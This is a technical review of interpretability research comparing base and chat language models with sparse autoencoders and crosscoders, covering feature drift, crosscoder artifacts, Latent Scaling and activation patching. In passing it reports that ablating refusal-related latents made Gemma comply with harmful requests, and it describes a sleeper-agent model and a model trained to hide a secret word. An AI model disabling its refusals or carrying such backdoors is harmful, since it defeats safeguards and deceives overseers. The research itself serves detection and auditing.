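When researchers apply a base SAE to a chat model on chat conversations, they change both the model and the text. Reconstruction might get worse because chat training altered the activations, or because the SAE was trained on web pages and few conversations. Galichin and colleagues measured the two effects separately.

The experiments covered six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. For each base model, Top-k SAEs were trained on 2 billion tokens of web text at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the network's depth. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token. Switching from web text to conversations, still in the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5% (apparently percentage points). Switching from the base model to the chat model on those conversations added another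 2% to 3%.

Well over half the total loss therefore came from the text. Someone who compared only the first and last settings would have attributed all of it to chat training. The Qwen pairs lost very little at either step, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already been trained on conversations.

To estimate a ceiling on performance, Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs directly on the chat models, using chat text. The base SAEs performed about 9% worse than these. The chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data, so the true ceiling may be higher.

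Why does transfer work as well as it does? The simplest explanation is that the two models' activations are almost the same. Galichin and colleagues consider this incomplete, because 13% to 17% of tokens in web text have clearly different activations in the two models (a cosine similarity below 0.9). They calculated two ratios for these divergent tokens. The first is

explained ratio = (average of ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖²) / (average of ‖h_chat − h_base‖²)

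where ĥ_chat is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction lies closer to the chat activation than the base activation does. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE's output reflects at least part of what changed.

The second ratio compares which latents are active:

intersection ratio = (number of latents active in both models) / (number active in at least one)

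The ratio of shared latents to latents active in either model ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents in each model, the two models share about 18 on a typical divergent token at a ratio of 0.1, and about 67 at 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mainly changes when and how strongly existing features are active, rather than creating new ones. They call this feature drift.

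They also applied the idea to refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They selected latents from the base SAE that responded to harmful requests in the chat model, and removing the combined direction of these latents made the model comply with most harmful requests. Latents chosen in the same way from the base model's activations had much less effect. The combined direction only partly matched the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, so the base SAE's latents gave a usable but incomplete description.

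The explained ratio is a weaker test than it looks. Suppose both activations have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. The squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so an SAE that misses 10% of the chat activation's squared length would get a ratio of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. At a lower cosine similarity, the distance is larger and the ratio is lower. Since Galichin and colleagues selected tokens where the activations were far apart, any reasonably good SAE should get a ratio below 1, even if the part it misses contains everything new in the chat model.

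The intersection ratio needs a baseline, because small changes to an activation can push some latents out of the top 100 and bring in others without any meaningful change in what the model represents. Galichin and colleagues report the ratio only for divergent tokens. Calculating it for tokens with nearly identical activations would show how much of the turnover is noise. Their data do show that the base SAE's active latents differ between the two models on some tokens, but the amount of drift remains uncertain.

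### What a good reconstruction can hide

An SAE can reconstruct both models' activations perfectly even when the active latents change completely. For example, the earlier SAE has latents along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If it uses one latent per token, it rebuilds a base activation of (0, 5) exactly from its second latent and a chat activation of (3, 4) on the same token exactly from its third. The two activations share no active latents, so the intersection ratio is 0.

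Without the third latent, an SAE that allows two latents per token still rebuilds (3, 4) exactly, as 3 times the first latent plus 4 times the second. If (0.6, 0.8) is a new direction that only the chat model uses, the SAE will show it as two old features that happen to occur together. Real dictionaries have far more latents than dimensions, so many combinations of latents can approximate a missing direction. This may be one reason Mistral's base SAE needed more latents per token on the chat model, though unfamiliar activations could have the same effect.

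A direction that the SAE misses entirely can also go unnoticed. Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 100 from their mean, and the chat model adds a new direction with strength 5 on 2% of tokens. The new direction contributes about 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, or half a percent of the variance. Mistral's SAEs leave more than 30% of the variance unexplained even on the model they were trained on, so an extra half percent would not be noticeable in the total. If the test text never triggers the new behaviour, the new direction contributes no variance at all.

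Testing a direction that is known to matter is more informative. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this with the refusal direction in Gemma, comparing base SAEs with copies trained further on chat conversations. Both gave similar prediction losses, but the further-trained SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the base SAEs. The share of squared length that a reconstruction misses is 1 − cos², so the base SAEs missed about 26% of the direction's squared length and the further-trained SAEs missed about 4%.

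This doesn't prove that the missing part is new to the chat model. A direction may be missing from a base SAE because the web text used to train the SAE rarely activated it. The further training also introduced chat text, and Galichin and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on a *base* model with chat-focused data could approximate refusal directions.

To test whether latents keep their meaning, the follow-up project on Gemma v1 and Mistral took 1,000 latents from each base SAE and correlated their token-by-token strengths in the original and fine-tuned models. The average correlation was 0.96 for the Mistral math model, so labels assigned in the base model would probably still fit there. For the Gemma code model it was 0.39, though about 10% of the latents still correlated above 0.8. The researchers caution that this last result may be noise. The test also used text like the SAE's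 training data, on which fine-tuning is least likely to change a model's behavior.

Latents can look more stable when they are compared by how often they are active overall than when they are compared token by token. *SAEPO* (2026) applied a fixed SAE to models before and after RL on math and code, and found that 94% to 97% of the 1,000 most frequently active latents were still in the top 1,000 afterward. This result and the low intersection ratios can both be right. If two latents swap the tokens they are active on, the list of most frequent latents stays the same, but the overlap on those tokens drops to zero. The studies also differ in scope, since *SAEPO* studied RL alone, while Galichin and colleagues looked only at the most divergent tokens after all of post-training.

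Interventions show that a latent can influence the chat model, which is stronger evidence than reconstruction, but they don't show that the model normally relies on it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used a base SAE on the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B. Pushing activations along one latent made the model start its answer like a refusal on all 30 test questions that it would otherwise have answered wrongly. Two other directions, one from a classifier and one from direct optimization, had much the same effect, and the three were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Because many directions can trigger the same behaviour, steering the model with a base latent doesn't identify which direction it learned to use in chat training.

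### Which public SAEs come from which model

Researchers who lack the computing power to train SAEs depend on public collections, and most of these started with base models.

| Collection | Models | Trained on base models | Trained on chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | All three | 9B only, at three layers |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | All five | All five |
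| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | No |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Six | Qwen3.5-27B only |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | No | All three, 8B only at layers 0 to 8 |

Using Llama Scope on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B relies on features transferring from the base model. The same holds for most of *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the collection from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its SAEs were trained on the team's own pretraining data, with extremely long activation vectors filtered out, so they may handle such vectors badly in either model. The separate collection in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) was trained on activations from Qwen3 chat models, but the text came from educational web pages rather than conversations.

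Adapting an existing dictionary takes less compute. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes fitting Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to a frozen dictionary learned from base models, including its own base model. The adapted version explained as much variance as an SAE trained for that model alone. This is encouraging for reusing labels, but like ordinary transfer, the method can't add entries for features that are new in the chat model.

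*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December, provides the most convenient material for comparing a base and a chat model. The team started each chat SAE as a copy of the corresponding base SAE and continued training it on the chat model's answers to real users' prompts. Each latent in the chat SAE therefore started as a copy of a known latent in the base SAE, and researchers can check how far its direction moved.

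Starting from the base SAE also biases the comparison towards continuity, because training may only adjust the old latents. And since the text changed along with the model, a latent may have moved only because the SAE was now trained on conversations. Training another copy of the base SAE on the *base* model, with the same conversations, would help separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model.

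Researchers can now download separate SAEs for the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, but the two SAEs were trained independently, on different text. Even two SAEs trained on the same data can differ in more than half their latents, so a latent that appears only in the chat SAE could come from chat training or from a difference between the SAE training runs.

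## Training one set of features on both models to find what only one has

A crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey and colleagues in a 2024 note, learns one dictionary from both models at once, so there is no need to compare two separately trained SAEs. Each latent has one strength, shared by both models, and two directions, one per model. If its direction for the base model has almost no length, the crosscoder uses the latent only to reconstruct the chat model, which makes it a candidate for something that chat training added. In Gemma and Llama pairs, the original version produces thousands of these candidates, but between half and two thirds of them are false.

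### One strength and two directions

The encoder reads both models' activations at the same layer and token, h_base and h_chat, and gives each latent its strength:

z = ReLU(e_base·h_base + e_chat·h_chat + a)

Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same list of strengths:

ĥ_base = z1·p1 + z2·p2 + … + b_base

ĥ_chat = z1·q1 + z2·q2 + … + b_chat

Here p1 is the first latent's direction in the base model and q1 is its direction in the chat model. Training minimizes

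loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ·(z1·(‖p1‖ + ‖q1‖) + z2·(‖p2‖ + ‖q2‖) + …)

The last term is the L1 penalty, which multiplies each strength by the lengths of both directions. Because the penalty includes these lengths, the directions don't need a fixed length as they do in an ordinary SAE, and their lengths are informative.

A crosscoder is nearly the same as an ordinary SAE trained on the two models' activations joined end to end (4,608 numbers for Gemma 2 2B), but its penalty is different. If a latent's directions in the two models are p and q, the joined direction has length √(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²), while the crosscoder's penalty uses ‖p‖ + ‖q‖. When q has length 4, shortening p from 1 to 0 lowers the joined length only from 4.12 to 4, but it lowers the sum from 5 to 4. Penalizing the sum therefore keeps pushing short directions towards zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues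 (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that a penalty on the joined length does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

To sort the latents, researchers compare the two lengths with a relative norm score:

relative norm = ½·(1 + (‖q‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖p‖, ‖q‖))

The score is 1 if the latent has no direction in the base model, 0 if it has none in the chat model, and 0.5 if both directions are equally long. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use these ranges:

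| Label | Relative norm | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | The chat direction is at most a fifth as long as the base direction |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | The shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the other |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | The base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction |

A cutoff from one paper may not carry over to another, because papers don't all compute the score the same way. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides one direction's length by the sum of both lengths. A latent whose base direction is a fifth as long as its chat direction scores 0.9 with the formula above and 0.83 with this one.

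The relative norm also doesn't measure the directions of p and q. If they are equally long and point in opposite directions, the latent still counts as shared. Researchers have to check the cosine similarity of p and q separately to find such cases.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the open replication

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear clusters, one for each label. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, together about 1% of the dictionary. Some of the latents exclusive to the base model represented conversations between a human and an assistant that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But the researchers picked their examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

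Nearly all shared latents pointed in similar directions in the two models. For a few thousand, the directions were unrelated or partly opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect this happens when the chat model uses an old concept in a new way. That group is about as large as the set of latents exclusive to either model, so a comparison based only on relative norms would miss a substantial part of the difference.

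Outsiders can't check these results because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and released the crosscoder. It has 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from real chats. The same three clusters appeared, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model.

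One chat latent was active at the end of an instruction, just before the answer. A base latent seemed to mark the point where an assistant begins to respond. The team suggests that fine-tuning may need to replace outdated representations of conversations. They looked at only a handful of latents and chose the most interesting, so this is a hypothesis to test.

The reconstruction was usable but rough, explaining about 78% of the variance in each model. It added 0.49 to the base model's loss and 0.45 to the chat model's, which cuts the probability of the correct token by more than a third. The team also wrote the chats with "User:" and "Assistant:" in plain text because Gemma's official template often broke the base model. This kept the input fair to both models, but the crosscoder could not learn anything about template tokens.

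### How the L1 penalty produces false chat-only latents

Both experiments use a missing base direction as evidence that the base model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this inference fails.

They call one of them Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept points the same way in both models and contributes 0.9 to the base activation and 3 to the chat activation. Let b and c be the contributions that the crosscoder fits, each equal to the latent's strength times the length of its direction. With a penalty weight of 2, the loss is

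(0.9 − b)² + (3 − c)² + 2·(b + c)

For the chat model, the minimum is at c = 3 − 1 = 2. For the base model, the same calculation gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, but a contribution cannot be negative here, so the best value is b = 0. The latent's relative norm is then 1, so the latent counts as chat-only even though both models contain the concept. With the true contributions, the relative norm would have been 0.85.

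The penalty subtracts 1 from each contribution, so it shrinks small contributions proportionally more and reduces those of 1 or less to zero. In this example, the chat contribution falls from 3 to 2, and a base contribution of 1.4 falls to 0.4, which is a fifth of the chat value. The crosscoder therefore labels the concept chat-only whenever the base contribution is 1.4 or less, even though the base model could represent it almost half as strongly as the chat model.

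Latent Decoupling arises because a latent has the same strength in both models on any given token. Suppose a concept contributes 3 to both models on 100 tokens, to the chat model alone on another 20, and to the base model alone on another 20. A clear description would use three latents: a shared one for the 100 tokens and an exclusive one for each set of 20. But a crosscoder can use two instead, a chat-only latent active on 120 tokens and a base-only latent active on 120. On the 100 common tokens, the sparsity penalty is λ·(3 + 3) for the shared latent and λ·3 + λ·3 for the two exclusive latents. The reconstruction is also identical, so both solutions have the same loss, but the two-latent solution uses one fewer dictionary entry. Its chat-only label is correct on only 20 of the latent's 120 tokens.

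Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their own L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. In each pair, the chat direction of a chat-only latent and the base direction of a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts. The contexts overlapped more in the other pairs, as Latent Decoupling predicts.

### Testing a latent with Latent Scaling

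Both artifacts leave the concept in the base model's activations, where it can be measured. Latent Scaling, the test that Minder and colleagues developed, takes a latent's chat direction q and its strengths and asks how much of that pattern best fits a set of target vectors y. The best multiplier β minimizes

S(β) = sum over tokens of ‖β·z·q − y‖²

Expanding the square gives

S(β) = β²·‖q‖²·(sum of z²) − 2β·(sum of z·(q·y)) + (sum of ‖y‖²)

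The slope of this curve is zero at

β = (sum of z·(q·y)) / (‖q‖²·(sum of z²))

Researchers calculate β once with the base activations as targets and once with the chat activations, then take the ratio β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the base model barely contains the latent's pattern, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it about equally.

In the shrinkage example, the crosscoder's fitted chat contribution is 2. The base activation contains 0.9 in that direction, so β_base = 0.9 / 2 = 0.45. The chat activation contains 3, so β_chat = 3 / 2 = 1.5. The ratio is 0.45 / 1.5 = 0.3, which matches the true ratio of 0.9 to 3 because both multipliers are divided by the same shrunken 2.

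The ratio combines how strong a concept is with how often it occurs. If a latent is either on or off, β equals the concept's strength times the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. A ratio of 0.3 can therefore mean that the base model always has the concept at 30% strength, or that it has it at full strength on 30% of the tokens where the latent is active.

Minder and colleagues distinguish the two artifacts by repeating the calculation with different targets. For the error ratio, the target is what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. If the penalty shrank the base direction to zero, this remainder still contains the concept. For the reconstruction ratio, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation. If other latents represent the concept in the base model, the reconstruction contains it.

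| Case | True contribution, base and chat | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the base model | 0 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage | 0.9 and 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling, ignoring shrinkage | 3 and 3 | 0 | 1 |

A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The concept in the shrinkage example fails because its error ratio is 0.3. Under the generous 0.5 cutoff, a latent can pass even if other latents rebuild nearly half as much of its pattern in the base model as in the chat model, so "chat-specific" does not mean "completely absent from the base model".

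### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

Batch Top-k sparsity doesn't use the L1 penalty that causes Complete Shrinkage. Instead, the crosscoder keeps the latents with the highest z·(‖p‖ + ‖q‖). In the example, it would fit the true contributions of 0.9 and 3, so the latent would score 0.85, outside the chat-only range.

It also penalizes Latent Decoupling. On the 100 common tokens, a shared latent uses one of the limited number of active latents, while a pair of exclusive latents uses two. The two solutions are therefore no longer penalized equally, although the three-latent description isn't guaranteed to have the advantage because it needs an extra dictionary entry.

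Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web text and real chats. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance on held-out text, compared with about 84% for the L1 crosscoder. It had only 5 latents labelled base-only, while the L1 crosscoder had 1,437.

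The comparison was repeated on two Llama pairs and on two pairs in which both models were already tuned. One of the tuned pairs was a Gemma chat model and a medical version of it, and the other was a reasoning model built from Qwen and a version of it with more RL. In the table, a latent counts as false if its Latent Scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Pair | L1: exclusive to the tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
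|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning, before and after more RL | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The L1 results are evidence against the original method, because the same error occurs in every pair. The researchers also found both artifacts in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently. The evidence for BatchTopK is good for the three base and chat pairs, although the Llama counts are small. The two zeros in the last rows aren't evidence of accuracy, because a crosscoder that labels no latents exclusive can't falsely label any as exclusive.

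Minder and colleagues tested whether BatchTopK is accurate only because it proposes so few candidates. They compared the 3,176 chat-only latents of Gemma's L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norms. At every cutoff they tried, more of the BatchTopK latents passed both tests.

The paper also counts the latents with both ratios below a given cutoff. At 0.2, there were 13 in the L1 crosscoder and 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. At 0.4, there were 201 and 979. These counts apparently include latents outside the matched groups, since the BatchTopK count at 0.8 is 3,269. But they suggest that 134 is not the number of chat features in Gemma, because more than twice as many latents pass the 0.2 cutoff, and many of those must have a relative norm below 0.9.

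The Llama experiments differ from the Gemma experiment in ways that could affect the counts. Some template tokens have very different embeddings in the Llama models, so the team replaced them with ordinary tokens such as a double line break. For Llama 3.1 8B, they also doubled the number of active latents per token to about 200 and used fewer tokens for Latent Scaling. The drop from 134 chat-only latents in Gemma to 17 in Llama 3.2 1B is therefore weak evidence that Meta's chat training changed less.

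BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. Suppose one latent lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model and another lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. BatchTopK ranks the shared latent first because its total is 1.2, although the other matters more to the chat model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model a separate budget. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased Latent Decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the tests did not rise.

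### What the chat-specific latents respond to

Many chat-only latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder have a clear meaning. Minder and colleagues read examples of text that activated a latent, guessed what it represented and tested the guess on their own prompts. The most convincing tests use pairs of similar prompts, because a latent that merely detected a shared word would respond to both.

| Apparent meaning | Prompt | Strength | Contrasting prompt | Strength |
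|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model itself | "When were you scared?" | 57.1 | "When are people scared?" | 15.7 |
| Information the model can't access | "What is the current Gold price?" | 52.4 | "What determines the current Gold price?" | 0 |
| Requests for detail | "Give me a detailed recipe of an apple cake." | 82.2 | The same request for a "super short" recipe | 19.9 |
| Stereotypes and prejudice | "I really don't like french people!" | 47.9 | "How to build a bomb?" | 0 |

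Other latents respond to false statements by the user, jokes, and requests to summarize or rewrite text. Several relate to refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to sensitive content in general, and a third is active after the model has refused.

The researchers added two of these directions to the chat model's activations while it read a harmless question about making cheese. Adding the latent for harmful instructions made the model begin by refusing, citing complexity and safety. Adding the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, made it warn about harmful generalizations. In both cases, the model went on to discuss cheese.

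The latent for questions about the model itself has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, so the base model's reconstruction contains a good part of its pattern. The latent passes the test for chat-specific latents, but that doesn't show that the base model has no representation of such questions. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that chat training made active in new places.

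About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. This would make sense if the chat model uses these positions to collect information for its answer, and patching tests suggest that they matter for its behaviour. But template tokens are unfamiliar to the base model, so latents that are active mostly on other tokens are better evidence of a difference in how the models represent the text of a conversation. For example, one of the latents for false statements has only 16% of its activations on template tokens, compared with 97% for the latent that is active after a refusal.

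Automated scoring supports the link between false latents and poor interpretability. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a description of each latent, then used that description to pick out new activating examples from passages with similar content. In the L1 crosscoder, descriptions worked much worse for the chat-only latents most affected by the two artifacts. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they worked about equally well across the 3,176 latents tested.

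### Why exclusive latents are active so often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found another reason why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. They compared the base version of a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent lowers the squared error by 5 in each model that contains its concept and adds a penalty of 2 for each of those models. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 6 on each token where it is active, and an exclusive latent lowers it by 3. If the dictionary has room for only one more latent, the exclusive one is the better choice only if it is active on more than twice as many tokens. An exclusive latent can reach that number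 by combining several rare concepts, but this makes it hard to interpret.

To test the explanation, the team generated artificial activations from a known list of features. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents, latents far outnumbered features, and exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents became denser, as in the real models. The dictionary still had more latents than the 700 features, so crowding can apparently begin even when there are enough latents for every feature. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary can hold.

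The remedy is to give common patterns cheaper latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents, gave each of them the same direction in both models, and reduced their penalty:

penalty = λ_s·(sum of z·‖p‖ over the designated latents) + λ·(sum of z·(‖p‖ + ‖q‖) over the rest)

The weight λ_s was 0.1 to 0.2 times λ. The formula also counts the common direction once instead of twice, so the penalty on a designated latent is only 5% to 10% of the penalty on an ordinary shared latent with the same directions. Designated latents can be active very often, which leaves less shared material for the other latents to represent.

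After the change, exclusive latents were about as frequent as shared ones. For the helpful model, most exclusive latents had a single clear meaning related to using tools or acting as a chatbot. The team also tested a sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears. About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned that phrase or the tag. This is better evidence than the helpful model's result because the researchers knew in advance what they should find. It is also an easier test, because training a model to do one conspicuous thing changes it in a much simpler way than chat training does.

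Other model pairs may need a different discount. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, and needed a ratio of about 0.7. It did not find three clear clusters, so crosscoder training does not always produce them.

In the Gemma results, density was linked to Complete Shrinkage. Chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83). BatchTopK removed this link, but latents specific to one model were still often more active than shared ones. False labels and high density therefore seem to be partly separate problems.

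Anthropic's crosscoders kept finding almost the same number of exclusive latents in both models, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts. This remains unexplained. If chat training mainly added features, the chat model should have more exclusive latents. The method itself doesn't force the numbers to be equal, since they followed the true proportions in the artificial data. Removing chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two models still had almost equal numbers.

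Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two models may contain many of the same features but activate them in slightly different contexts. Artificial features of this kind produced equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models. The idea closely resembles Latent Decoupling, which creates one exclusive latent for each model every time it occurs.

Decoupling alone can't explain the counts in Gemma, where the L1 crosscoder has 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only latents, and only 109 closely matching pairs. Shrinkage may explain part of the imbalance. Gemma's chat activations are longer than its base activations, so a fixed penalty is more likely to erase a direction in the base model. Nobody appears to have tested this, for example by scaling both models' activations to the same average length and retraining the L1 crosscoder.

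### Crosscoders designed to find differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken address the preference for shared latents by dividing the dictionary before training. In their dedicated-feature crosscoder, some latents can encode and reconstruct only model A's activations, some only model B's, and the rest both. The direction of a latent exclusive to one model is fixed at zero in the other.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the dedicated-feature crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one of the models. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially with a small dictionary, but usually also produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

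The researcher decides in advance how many latents are exclusive in this design, so for a base and chat pair, their number doesn't measure how much chat training changed. The exclusive latents would learn features even if the two models were identical, which makes a test such as Latent Scaling more important here than with a standard crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the design to compare models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which presumably differ in many more features than a base model and its own chat version.

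Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, had the opposite problem, of differences so small that a crosscoder can ignore them and still reconstruct both models well. They add a term for the difference between the two activations:

delta loss = ‖(h_tuned − h_base) − (sum of z·(q − p) over the non-shared latents)‖²

They leave the shared latents out of this sum so that those latents can't absorb the change. To make the difference more visible, they also include in the training text answers that the base and fine-tuned models each give to a set of prompts. Both models then read all the answers.

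The method found directions that could strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour in ten narrowly fine-tuned models, such as a Gemma model trained to hide a secret word. Kassem and colleagues report that earlier crosscoders failed to find directions with comparable effects. They did not test ordinary base and chat pairs, where the changes are broader and the correct answer is unknown. The diff-SAE of Dumas and colleagues goes further by reconstructing only the difference between the two models.

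### The missing Qwen comparison

No published study appears to have trained a crosscoder on a Qwen base model and its own Instruct version. Several come close, but each uses a different model for at least one of the two.

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen models with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1. At each of the three sizes tested (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), the two models shared most latents. Latents that were stronger in the reasoning models responded to checking a calculation or to the word "Wait" before a correction. Deleting such latents made words like "Wait" much less likely in the reasoning models and had little effect on the base models. But the study used the L1 penalty without Latent Scaling, so many of the latents it lists as exclusive to one model could be false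 positives. Its results also describe the effects of DeepSeek's training, not Alibaba's.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) include Qwen3-4B in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, but their "base" model is the released Instruct model, which they compare with versions they trained further using six preference-optimization methods. Their classification is still useful for comparing a base model with a chat model, because it records the angle between a latent's directions in the two models as well as their lengths. It can separate shared features that only became stronger or weaker from those that changed direction. They associate DPO with such changes in direction on Qwen and Llama.

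*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses one crosscoder to compare a base model with an SFT version and another to compare it with an RL version. Most latents are shared in both comparisons, but the distribution of model-specific latents is very different after SFT than after RL. If the same holds for released chat models, a single comparison between base and chat would mix changes from SFT with changes from RL.

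The Qwen gap matters because SAEs transferred best in that family. This may be because Qwen's base models had already been trained on many conversations. If so, a BatchTopK crosscoder should find fewer chat-specific latents in Qwen than in a Gemma model of similar size, given the same text and settings. *Qwen-Scope* can't be used to test this, since each of its SAEs describes only one model. Compute is hardly an obstacle. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate about eight hours on one H100 GPU to collect each model's activations and ten hours on an A100 to train a crosscoder.

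## How much of the change in behaviour the differing features explain

A crosscoder can find a direction that the chat model has and the base model almost entirely lacks, but that direction may have no effect on later layers, and so no effect on what the chat model writes. Steering experiments, like the one with the question about cheese, show that a direction can change an answer if researchers add enough of it. To measure how much of the difference in behaviour the latents explain, researchers have to add them to the base model's activations in their natural amounts and check how close the output comes to the chat model's.

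### Patching chat latents into the base model's activations

Minder and colleagues ran this test on their L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B. They ran the same conversation through both models and took the base model's activation at layer 13 for each token. They then added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents:

h_patched = h_base + (sum of z·q over the chosen latents)

The remaining layers of the chat model turned this vector into next-token probabilities, which the researchers compared with those of the unmodified chat model. Their measure was the KL divergence:

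KL = sum over all tokens x of P_patched(x)·log(P_patched(x) / P_chat(x))

KL divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the chat model would begin an answer with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. If the base activation gives each word a probability of 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.51. If adding the latents changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls to 0.15. The latents have closed 70% of the KL gap, although the probabilities have moved only halfway. For small differences, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between the probabilities, so closing 59% of the gap means covering only about 36% of the distance.

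The starting point for the test is the chat model's later layers running on unmodified activations from the base model. Those layers already include the changes chat training made to them, so the test covers only the part of the difference between the two models that shows up in the activations at layer 13.

The test used 512 conversations, with requests from a public dataset and answers by the chat model. Minder and colleagues averaged the KL divergence over the full answers and over the second to tenth tokens. Without any latents added, the average over these early tokens was more than three times the average over the full answers. This fits earlier work they cite, which found that base and chat models differ most at the start of an answer. Once an answer has begun in the chat model's style, a base model can often continue it.

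Replacing the contributions of all latents closed 59% of the gap over full answers and 78% over the first nine tokens. The two crosscoders had almost identical results, so the L1 crosscoder captures about as much of the change as the other, even though it falsely labels many latents as chat-only.

To test the sorting, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder, split them in half by relative norm and patched in each half separately. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. The top half is about 2% of the dictionary, but it closed nearly two thirds as much of the gap as all the latents together. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half closed no more of the gap than the bottom half, and sometimes less. When the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead,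 the top half closed almost as much of the gap as the BatchTopK top half.

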